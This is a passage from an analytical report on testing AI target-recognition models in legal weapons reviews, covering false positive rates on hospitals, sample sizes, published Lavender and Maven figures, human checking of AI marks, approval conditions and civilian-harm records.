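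The testers must report these chosen cases separately from a random sample. Suppose the model marks 2 of 200 hospitals drawn at random and 10 of 50 that outsiders picked as difficult. The random sample gives an estimated false positive rate of 1% for the region's hospitals, and the difficult cases show where the model fails. The combined figure, 12 of 250 or 4.8%, doesn't estimate the rate in any real place.

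Someone also has to establish the true status of each object from evidence outside the image, as in the label check. The testers should then keep the set secret from the supplier. A model with a true false positive rate of 5% on hospitals has about a 13% chance of making no errors on a set of 40. If the supplier submits ten such versions whose errors are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one makes no errors. Each time a supplier sees its results and retrains, the testers need at least some new sites.

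### How many hospitals a test needs

If the true rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent hospitals, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 40 hospitals the limit is about 7%, so a supplier whose model marked none of them can't rule out that it would mark one in 14. If the town has only 40 hospitals and the testers photographed all of them, they know how the model treats those photographs, but not how it will treat the same buildings under snow or with a wing missing.

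The next table gives the number of independent hospitals needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below a given figure.

| Rate to rule out | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The smallest sample takes the least work to collect, but a good model can easily fail the test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 hospitals. Allowing two errors in 628 raises its chance of passing to about 39%. The testers have to choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance. If they keep adding hospitals after each error until the result looks acceptable, the calculated limits on the error rate no longer hold.

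Repeated images of one site count for less than images of different sites. Let *k* be the number of hospitals, *m* the number of images of each, and ρ the correlation between errors on images of the same hospital, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the model treats every image of a hospital alike. The images are worth about

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten images of each of 30 hospitals and a correlation of 0.5, this is 300/5.5, or about 55. A clean result on those 300 images gives an upper limit of about 5%, not 1%. More photographs of the same 30 hospitals hardly help, since even a thousand of each would be worth no more than 60 independent images. If the model makes no errors, the testers can't estimate the correlation from the results, and the cautious course is to assume that it is 1 and count hospitals.

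Testing many kinds of object raises the required sample size again. If the testers compute a separate 95% limit for each of ten kinds, and the ten tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one limit is too low. To be 95% confident in all ten at once, they can use a 99.5% limit for each, which raises the number of hospitals needed from 299 to 528.

Some kinds of protected object are too rare for testers to show that the false positive rate is low. A region may have only 12 improvised clinics that anyone can safely identify, and even if the system mistakes none of them for a target, the upper limit on its false positive rate is 22%. Testers should report that limit for the clinics alone, because merging them with the hospitals would give a lower figure that mainly described the hospitals.

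### False alarms in forests without people

Experiments by Kim and colleagues show how much an average score can hide. They tested four open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user names in a text query, on 14,980 forest images. Some images showed people, and others showed clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags that the researchers had left on the ground. They counted how often each detector marked a "person" in 4,400 of the images without people, of which 4,220 showed belongings and 180 did not.

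The table gives results for a query that named people and all five kinds of belongings. The false alarms are marks that scored at least 0.25, and the last column shows the average of three training runs on forest images.

| Detector | Average precision for people, before training | People-free images with a false alarm, before | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 57.8 | 27% | 1,467 | 301 |
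| GLIP | 56.8 | 100% | 91,457 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 54.3 | 43% | 2,642 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 58.0 | 0% | 0 | 216 |

Before the extra training, GroundingDINO and GLIP were one point apart in average precision, but GLIP raised about 62 times as many false alarms. The average precision calculation included the images without people, so leaving them out can't explain why the scores were close. Average precision depends on how a model ranks its detections, so a detector can raise thousands of false alarms with little effect on its score as long as it ranks most real people above them.

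Part of the gap may exist only because GLIP gives higher scores to everything. OWLv2's zero may likewise reflect low scores overall, and a detector whose scores rarely reach 0.25 will also miss people at that threshold. A fair comparison would count both false alarms and missed people at the threshold each model would use in service.

In one case, where the query named only "person", extra training raised GroundingDINO's average precision from 56.5 to 64.7 but also raised its false alarms from 3,977 to about 5,172. Nearly four fifths of those false alarms fell on the belongings, which are the hard negatives in this setting. Naming the belongings in the query as well cut the trained model's false alarms by a factor of about 17. Kim and colleagues suggest that the detector calls a jacket a person when the query offers no better category, but they note that their results don't establish this.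 The model had seen only the longer query during training, so the short one may have been unfamiliar.

In a weapons review, the wording of a query is therefore part of the system under test. Changing "person" to "missing person" cut the trained GroundingDINO's average precision from 64.3 to 39.3. If operators can type their own queries, a test with the supplier's preferred wording may be a poor guide to performance in service. The result also gives some support to having a hospital class, although detecting jackets on a forest floor is very different from detecting clinics in a town.

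The counts are less precise than they look because the 4,400 images come from only 38 sequences of footage. If errors within a sequence had a correlation of 0.5, the images would provide only about as much information as 75 independent ones. Kim and colleagues report how much the results varied between training runs, but every run used the same 38 sequences, so that variation doesn't show how the detectors would perform in another forest.

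### Searching for groups of errors

Testers can calculate rates only for the groups they think of. If the model fails on hospitals with solar panels, the testers may not have recorded which hospitals have them. Some software therefore starts from the errors and looks for what they have in common.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool for object detectors. It takes each false positive and each missed object, along with a surrounding area twice as large, and uses an existing image model to turn both into lists of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists. A clustering program then looks for dense groups of errors and sets isolated ones aside as noise. The tool also finds correct detections that resemble each group, to estimate precision and recall there. Language models describe what the errors in a group seem to share, and a person can correct the description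 or define a new group to examine.

The surroundings of a marked object can reveal a cause of the error that the object itself does not. In one example, a car detector marked three barrels as a car. The wider view shows that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the mistake. Other errors were clustered at an airport. In a weapons test, a similar search might show that the hospitals marked as targets all have ambulances parked in rows, and the testers would then know what to photograph next.

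The method suits common errors better than rare ones. It might class false positives on six marked hospitals as noise if the hospitals look different from each other, although each one matters to a weapons reviewer. People should check every false positive on a specially protected object individually, which is manageable when there are only six. The tool also cannot find errors on kinds of building that are missing from the test images.

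A search through many groups will also turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose the true error rate is 1% for every building and the software examines 100 groups of 20 buildings each. One or two groups will probably contain at least two errors, an observed rate of 10% or more. The testers should treat each group the software finds as a hypothesis and collect new examples to test it. If hospitals with rows of ambulances really are a problem, the model will mark too many of the new ones as well.

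### Changing one condition at a time

Weather can greatly change a model's accuracy. According to the Kyiv Independent, which cites Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified tanks in various kinds of imagery 84% of the time. Project Maven's models were closer to 60%, and their accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A test set that mixed the seasons could hide this drop. If a tenth of the images showed snow and the model scored 60% on the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 57%.

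These percentages concern finding tanks and don't show whether snow also makes a model mark more hospitals as targets. Snow could reduce false marks by hiding the features that trigger them, or increase them by covering the playground that distinguishes a school from a barracks.

The most efficient way to test whether snow matters is to photograph the same hospitals in summer and under snow. Suppose the model marks one of 60 hospitals as a target in summer and seven in winter, including the one from summer. Six hospitals were then marked only in winter, and none only in summer. If snow made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time. The same totals from two different groups of 60 hospitals would be weaker evidence, with a corresponding chance of about 6%, because the winter group might happen to contain harder buildings.

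The same approach works for sensors, since one aircraft can carry both an ordinary camera and an infrared one. For damage, satellite archives sometimes hold images of the same hospital before and after a strike. A new region is harder, because the buildings, the weather, the streets and often the image quality all change together. Testers can't isolate the cause of a change in the hospital rate there, but they can still measure the rate. The borehole experiment is a good reason not to infer it from results elsewhere, since look-alikes from the Swiss site hardly helped in Alberta.

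Combinations of conditions are worth testing separately, because a model that performs well on ordinary photographs of snow and on infrared images taken in summer may fail on infrared images of snow, where a heated hospital and a heated barracks both appear as bright blocks on a dark background. Testers can start with the combinations that are most likely under the statement of expected use.

### What the 90% for Lavender counted

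The best-known accuracy figure for an AI targeting system is the 90% reported for Lavender. It comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff found that it identified Hamas affiliation with 90% accuracy, and the army then approved its sweeping use.

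The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify each target. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that the military has acknowledged, in very general terms, having a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

If the officers' account is right, the 90% is a precision. The staff sampled people whom the system had already marked, so the figure doesn't give the share of civilians that it marks or the share of militants that it misses. The officers said that 37,000 people were marked at the system's peak. If 10% of those marks were wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, which is less than 0.2% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Someone could then accurately describe the same system as 90% precise or as leaving more than 99.8% of civilians unmarked.

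Sampling error is a fairly small problem here, and the standard the staff checked against matters more. In a sample of 300 people, a 90% result has a margin of about three and a half percentage points either way. Civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and Hamas also ran ministries and emergency services, so affiliation with Hamas isn't the legal test. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as a correct result.

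The 90% figure also applies to only one threshold. An officer told the magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the system then flagged police officers and civil defence staff. Precision normally falls when the threshold is lowered, so the figure probably overstates the system's accuracy on those days.

None of this measures errors on buildings. According to the officers, the army often bombed marked people in their homes, but a correct judgement about a person doesn't establish that they were at home or who else was there. Human Rights Watch found less information about The Gospel, which lists buildings, than about Lavender, but thinks both probably use positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers train a model on confirmed examples of the target category and a large set of unlabelled examples. A hospital in that set is not a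 confirmed negative, so no one can calculate a false positive rate for hospitals until someone identifies the hospitals among the unlabelled buildings.

### Published figures for Maven

The figures for Project Maven span about nine years and measure different things. In December 2017, the Maven team tested its software on video from ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. UAS Vision reports that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time a few days into the trials, and around 80% just over a week in, after a handful of software updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives the same 80% figure and attributes it to Defense One. If the team adjusted the software to that video, the improvement may not have carried over to other places.

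A Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project describes special operators whose early Maven detections were wrong more than half the time. This could be consistent with the 80% figure, because software can find most of the targets even when most of its marks are wrong, as the model in the invented town does. Neither report of the 80% figure gives enough detail to tell whether it measured recall or precision.

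The comparison with soldiers, 84% against about 60%, comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg story. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the story's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise at an army base in North Carolina. The program suggested a target in satellite images, a decommissioned tank, then soldiers confirmed it and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A tank is military by nature and has a distinctive shape, so finding one is poor evidence of how well the program would judge buildings that are military only through use.

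*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, gives a later figure that does count false positives, reporting that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. By comparison, the model in the invented town makes about five false marks per square kilometre if the town covers 20 square kilometres. Ten might be modest in a dense city and very bad over empty fields, so a reviewer needs to know what was on the ground. The figure also doesn't show how many of the incorrect detections were hospitals and how many were tractors.

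A correct detection may still lead to an unlawful attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A helicopter attack on the vehicle killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A test that counts vehicles, such as the 2026 comparison of public detectors that merged tanks with vans, would score the detection as a success no matter who was inside. The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven's models aided, so outsiders can't calculate what share of those strikes hit civilians.

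None of these figures for Maven is a false positive rate for hospitals, schools or homes. If a supplier makes a similar claim, a reviewer can ask how many objects of each kind the test contained, how many the model marked, who established what the objects were, and where and when the sensor recorded them. A supplier that has run a proper test should be able to answer within a day.

### Testing the data and testing the finished system

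Checks on the data and tests of the finished system find different faults.

| Fault | Checking the data | Testing the finished system |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contains no improvised clinics | Reveals the gap | Reveals the errors only if the testers include clinics |
| Training and test labels come from the same outdated source | Reveals it if the checkers use outside evidence | Can count the errors as successes |
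| Snow or the type of sensor predicts the label | Shows that a shortcut is possible | Shows whether the model uses it, if the test breaks the pattern |
| Operators leave hospitals out of a text query | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it if operators write their own queries |
| A position error moves a mark onto the building next door | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it if the testers compare positions on the ground |
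| Hurried staff approve false marks | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it if the workload is realistic |

The data check can also be done before there is a model to test, but it doesn't give an error rate. A model trained on a dataset with 5,000 correctly labelled hospitals may still mark one hospital in ten as a target, because the sensor is too coarse or the training went badly.

A test of the model alone falls between the two. It measures the model's errors but leaves out the aircraft, the maps and the people. The finished system may do better than the model if staff catch most false marks, or worse if, for instance, the drone's link compresses the video so heavily that hospital markings disappear.

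Workload is the factor that small trials most easily miss. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, reports that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Suppose 2% of proposed targets are false, and staff can examine 1,000 a day carefully enough to catch 90% of the false ones, while any others go through unexamined. At the old volume, 20 proposals a day are false and two get through. When the volume rises to 5,000, 100 are false, but the staff still catch only 18, so 82 get through, although neither the model nor the staff has got worse. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result at both volumes.

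The choice of staff for a trial also matters. More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A dozen experienced analysts who know they are in a trial may not represent them well.

To measure how well staff catch errors, testers can mix known false marks into an exercise and count how many the staff approve. False marks on hospitals are too rare to wait for, but if staff approve none of 100 planted ones, the approval rate for similar marks has an upper limit of about 3%, assuming the cases are independent. Multiplying this rate by the model's own error rate may be misleading, because the model's real errors may differ from the planted marks. For example, if the model marks 15% of hospitals and staff approve 3% of the planted marks, the product is 0.45%, or about one hospital in 220.

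Multiplying the two rates is safe only if the planted false marks are as hard to catch as the model's real ones. People often mistake the same hospitals for barracks as the model does. If staff approve half of the model's false marks, the combined rate is 7.5%, or three of the town's 40 hospitals. The testers should therefore plant hospitals that the model got wrong, and show them to staff who don't know which marks are false.

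## Reaching the legal decision, attaching conditions and reopening the review

States have not agreed on a maximum error rate for target recognition. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and the CCW experts' draft of December 2025 contained no figure. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the US manual recognises no "fixed standard of evidence or proof" for deciding that something is a military objective. A reviewer who learns that a model marks 2% of hospitals as targets therefore has no agreed legal limit to compare that rate against.

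The error rate still matters, because the Protocol bans attacks with means that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. If an autonomous weapon attacked every building the model marked in the invented town, more than half of those buildings would be civilian, and its users could hardly claim to be directing it at military objectives. In the garrison town, about 96 of the 1,046 marked buildings would be civilian, which is better but still very hard to defend. Over desert containing only radar stations, the same weapon might be lawful. If the model only recommends targets, the harm depends on how well people check its marks. The legal finding therefore applies to a model used in a particular place, with a particular procedure for handling each mark. This fits Article 36, which covers weapons whose use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances".

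An agreed numerical limit would make reviews easier to compare. Vestner expects AI to make parts of targeting law more objective, and such a limit would be a step in that direction. But in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", partly because it doesn't reflect how armed forces choose targets. A state could still adopt its own cap on the hospital error rate as a matter of policy. Exceeding the cap would be a clear reason to withhold approval, although meeting it wouldn't prove that a particular attack was lawful.

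### Candidate standards for acceptable error

One proposal is to require a model to do at least as well as a person. People make terrible mistakes. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes the 2015 US bombing of the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. If a model would make fewer such errors, rejecting it could lead to more deaths.

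Comparing the model with human analysts is difficult because the result depends on the analysts' working conditions and on how many buildings each examines. A model can outperform a tired analyst with one image much more easily than a team that can telephone the health ministry. Suppose analysts wrongly mark 4% of the hospitals they examine and the model wrongly marks only 2%. If the analysts can examine 500 buildings a day, they will see about two of the invented town's hospitals and wrongly mark 0.08 of a hospital on average. The model examines all 10,000 buildings, including all 40 hospitals, and wrongly marks 0.8 on average. It has half the analysts' error rate but produces ten times as many false marks on hospitals. Copies of one model also repeat the same mistake everywhere, whereas two analysts may disagree about a clinic and start asking questions.

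Another proposal is to compare the model with weapons already in service, since it would be odd to refuse a munition that spares more civilians than the one it replaces. But only the total harm is comparable, because an unguided shell usually harms civilians by landing in the wrong place and a recognition model by selecting the wrong building. Records of that harm are often poor. The older weapon may also have been approved after a weak review or none. And a lower error rate could go with more civilian harm, because an army that would never shell a town might send a supposedly more discriminating weapon into it.

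"Everything feasible" has the advantage of being in the treaty. It also becomes more demanding as technology improves, according to another post in the Lieber Institute's series on the US manual. If the developers could halve the hospital error rate by spending a month adding clinics to the data, the reviewer would have a good argument for requiring it. But Article 57 applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, not those who approve weapons, and it sets no minimum level of performance. A developer could do everything feasible and still produce a model that marks one hospital in five. The US manual's wording is weaker still. It refers to "feasible precautions" without "all", and two members of Congress criticised this omission for lowering the standard.

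Feasibility seems most useful to a reviewer in deciding whether to demand more work. The comparison with human performance can serve as a minimum standard, measured separately for each kind of protected object and at the volume the armed forces expect. Neither settles the legal question of whether commanders who use the model as intended can still meet their own duties.

### How much doubt bars an attack

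Those duties include deciding what to do when a building's status is uncertain. The presumption in Article 52(3) covers homes, schools and similar objects. The treaty is worded differently for people, whom attackers must "consider" to be civilians in case of doubt. Arthur van Coller explains in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* that the drafters avoided the word "presume" for people because they expected it to cause difficulties.

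The United States is not a party to the Protocol. In the 2015 edition of its manual, the Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than is possible in war, and might encourage defenders to mix military and civilian objects. In July 2023 it reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

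The revised manual still permits commanders to attack when they "have some doubt". They must decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other obligations to reduce the risk to civilians. Good faith requires an honest and genuine belief that the object is a military objective, and speculation isn't enough. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

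Among critics of the change, Dunlap (2023) argues in *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* that it could endanger both groups, while Nasu and Watts doubt that customary law contains the presumption of civilian status. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objects that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that a lawyer can't sensibly tell a commander to presume civilian status without stating how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Schmitt, one of the supporters, thinks the revision matches both customary law and how commanders make decisions. He reads it as requiring a positive conclusion that the target is military, while accepting that some uncertainty may remain.

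Cox's objection is strong, but dropping the presumption wouldn't supply the missing figure. Van Coller would replace "presume" with "treat as" civilian, which makes it clearer what soldiers should do but still gives no figure. Other states don't provide one either. Britain's manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, while many others refer simply to "doubt". The required certainty may also vary with the setting. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that the law itself may sometimes require something close to near certainty, particularly away from recognised war zones.

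Some cases are clear even without a numerical threshold. About 48% of the model's marks in the invented town are correct. An officer who knows this can't honestly believe, from a mark alone, that a building there is military. In the garrison town 91% are correct, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about the remaining doubt, especially if other checks were possible. The approval should therefore state what share of marks commanders can expect to be correct in each place. For hospitals, no share would be high enough by itself, because of the warning requirement.

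### Approving, restricting, sending back or refusing

The reviewer can approve the model, approve it with conditions, send it back for more data or refuse it. Approval without conditions makes sense if tests cover the whole expected use and show acceptable errors throughout. A model that finds warships on the open sea is more likely to meet this standard than one that marks buildings in towns.

Conditions work when a model performs acceptably in some identifiable circumstances but not in others. Buchan suggests limiting a system to defensive use or to stable, predictable environments, or requiring direct human control throughout its deployment. Australia's guide allows a reviewer to find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations for its use.

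Sending a model back is better when the fault would also affect the permitted uses. For example, false labels in the test set make the error rates for every region unreliable. Sending it back is also better when evidence is missing but the developer could easily collect it. Refusal is appropriate when more data won't help, for instance when a sensor can't distinguish hospitals from barracks and the army wants an autonomous weapon to attack barracks in towns.

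Buchan gives an example of turning test results into conditions on use. An unmanned vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable terrain and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only where it can comply with the principle of distinction.

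Speed, terrain and weather differ between these two tests, so the results don't show how the vehicle performs at low speed in heavy rain. Until someone tests that combination, the checklist should require low speed, stable terrain and good weather together. Setting only a speed limit would mean guessing that speed caused the errors. The reviewer also needs the measured speeds, since "low" could mean walking pace to the tester and 30 kilometres an hour to the driver.

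Designers can build some limits into the machine. The vehicle could lock its gun above the tested speed, which is more dependable than asking a crew under fire to remember a checklist. Buchan quotes Marco Sassòli's observation that lawful use may depend on "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". Other conditions belong in the rules of engagement or operating procedures, where commanders will see them. States often classify their weapons reviews, so a condition recorded only in the review may never reach the operators who need to follow it.

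### An invented case

An army wants a decision-support model to mark possible military buildings in two regions, a coast and its highlands. The model will use ordinary and infrared cameras, and people will decide on every attack.

The reviewer first finds that 15 of 100 sampled military labels based on old evidence are wrong, and that the test set uses the same source. Restricting where the model is used would not fix this, so the reviewer sends the model back. The developer removes the old labels, retrains the model and has independent testers repeat the tests. The second set of findings supports approval with conditions.

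| Finding | Written condition |
|---|---|
| On the coast, with the ordinary camera, the model marked 2 of 700 hospitals, so the true rate is probably below 1% | Staff may use marks from the ordinary camera on the coast, subject to the conditions below |
| The data contain no hospitals in the highlands | In the highlands, staff may not use marks within one kilometre of a known or reported medical facility, or in any settlement whose list of such facilities is over 30 days old |
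| In infrared, the model marked 3 of 60 coastal hospitals, so the true rate could be as high as 12% | Infrared marks may prompt further observation but may not support a proposal to attack |
| The data contain no images of snow | The software withholds all marks when snow covers the ground |
| The model marked none of 12 improvised clinics, but the true rate could be as high as 22% | For every marked building, staff must record recent evidence of military use that does not come from the model |
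| Staff approved 20 of 100 planted false marks with two minutes for each, and 4 of 100 with twenty minutes | Each analyst may review at most 24 marks in an eight-hour shift |
| The testers used a threshold of 0.99 | Commanders may raise the threshold but may not lower it without a new review |

The highlands condition protects only hospitals that somebody has reported. A list compiled last week may omit a clinic that opened yesterday or one that its staff are hiding. For decision support, the requirement for independent evidence reduces this danger. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer should probably exclude the highlands altogether until testers have measured the error rate there.

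The coastal result doesn't rule out errors either. If the coast has 300 hospitals, the model could still mark two or three of them. The reviewer accepts that some false marks will reach the staff and relies on the other conditions to stop them. The exercise with planted marks matters because those conditions need their own evidence.

The conditions are specific because an officer has to apply them quickly. An officer can measure one kilometre on a map and check the date on a list, but would have to interpret an instruction like "exercise caution near hospitals". The software should log each use so that investigators can later find out whether staff followed the conditions.

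### Whether human approval makes dataset faults harmless

There is considerable evidence that people often don't check a model's output independently or don't have enough time to. This weakens an argument a supplier might make, that most of these conditions are unnecessary because a person approves each attack and will catch the model's mistakes.

In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually but not always right. These participants did worse on a monitoring task than people without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants weren't choosing military targets, so the experiment can't provide an error rate for targeting staff, but it gives good reason not to assume that adding a person removes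 the machine's errors.

The reported use of Lavender is closer to the case at hand. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputes this account. If it is right, a reviewer could approve 180 targets an hour. A reviewer can notice an obvious mismatch in 20 seconds but would hardly have time to find a recent photograph, compare it with a list of hospitals and ask a colleague about a discrepancy.

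People don't always defer to machines. According to Lawfare, the special operators who received Maven's first algorithms in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. The safety staff at Kenwood High School cancelled the false gun alert within two minutes. So human checking can work, and staff may reject a poor system outright. But if a system produces many false marks, staff can get used to dismissing all its output, including a correct warning that a building is a hospital.

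A second computer system may only appear to provide a check. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, explains in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries chain together several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws. If one system marks a school as a target because of an outdated record and another uses the same record to raise the school's priority, an officer may mistake one source for two that agree.

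Human Rights Watch (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, military systems operate at a speed and scale their users can mentally handle and life-and-death decisions are no longer automated in practice. A reviewer can make part of this measurable by limiting the number of marks per analyst, as in the invented case. The limit has to be enforced even on busy days, unlike the alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike.

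### Events that should reopen the review

An approval is reliable only to the extent that its evidence matches how the system is currently used. A change can make the old error rates out of date whether or not it makes the model legally new. The approval should therefore list the events that require another review and name the person who must report them.

| Event | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
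| New training data or corrected labels | Error rates for each kind of protected object, using sites that neither version trained on |
| A new region, season or sensor | A coverage count and a local test before operational use |
| A changed threshold | Error rates and expected precision at the new setting |
| More marks per analyst, or less experienced staff | A repeat of the exercise with planted false marks |
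| A change in the state's legal obligations | A comparison of the expected use with the new rule |
| A mistaken strike, or a credible report of one | The images, scores, model version and human decisions behind it |

Using a system in a new region calls for particular caution. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept, reports, from Katrina Manson's book, that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those models are old, but in their foreword to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI, two Dutch ministers still name a mismatch between training data and the situation on the ground as a possible vulnerability.

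Buchan holds that a change in a state's legal obligations requires a new review even if the weapon stays the same. A treaty on autonomous weapons could change those obligations. An expiry date on the approval would also be sensible, since gradual changes, such as more clinics moving into converted houses, may never trigger a report.

A single mistaken strike doesn't prove that the approved error rate was wrong. If the true rate is one hospital in 1,000 and the region has 300 hospitals, there is about a 26% chance that the model marks at least one as a target. The chance that it marks three or more is only about 0.4%, so a third marked hospital would be strong evidence of a higher rate. But even one strike on a hospital justifies an immediate investigation, and usually a pause in similar uses, because whatever caused it may affect the next attack too.

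A credible report of civilian harm should be enough to reopen the review, without waiting for an official admission. The United States did not accept until August 2026 that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). If a faulty model had contributed to such strikes, waiting for the admission would have left it in use for more than a year.

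### Returning confirmed errors to the data

Investigators first have to establish what went wrong. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of incidents, describes a pilot who associated information about a threat with the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. Adding that location to the training data as a hard negative would not have helped, because nobody had confused its appearance with that of a target.

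If the model did mark a protected building, the developer should recover the image the model processed before the strike, because a photograph of the ruins would not show the building as it looked when the model marked it. Once someone has confirmed the building's status and corrected the records, the developer can add the image as a hard negative. One building is only one example, so the developer should also look for others like it, train on some and keep the rest for testing.

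This process depends on someone discovering the error, and unreported errors can make the training data worse. Suppose forces strike 400 buildings that the model marked, 20 of them civilian, and investigators confirm only five of the mistakes. If staff record the other 395 strikes as successful attacks on military buildings, the training set can gain five hard negatives but also 15 civilian buildings labelled as military. Staff should therefore label a strike "unknown" and keep it out of training unless investigators have confirmed what the building was.

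US reporting on Somalia shows how large the gap in the record can be. As of February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties there in more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents listing seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. These reports are unproven, but developers who used only the official admissions would have had one incident to learn from. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

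The Pentagon has acknowledged killing more than 150 civilians worldwide in 2025, excluding its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*). *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that dozens of victims from that year remain unaccounted for. Future investigations may be harder because the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme, and criticism of the cuts may lead to its partial restoration (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).

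Even an acknowledged civilian death may not be traceable to a model. A US official credited Maven with helping to identify targets for air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command said it "did not know" when asked about the use of AI. Without a log connecting each strike to the model's output, developers can't tell whether such a death involved a false mark, a correct mark with civilians nearby or no mark at all.

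### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The same lack of records limits attempts to measure what Maven has done to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The Intercept published the analysis with Airwars, which supplied the data, in November 2026. Bot Mutiny gives these figures from it:

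| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike to about 0.52 accounts for the other 19.

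The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this rise could be due to chance. If the strikes were independent and the true share hadn't changed, a difference this large would still appear roughly one time in four.

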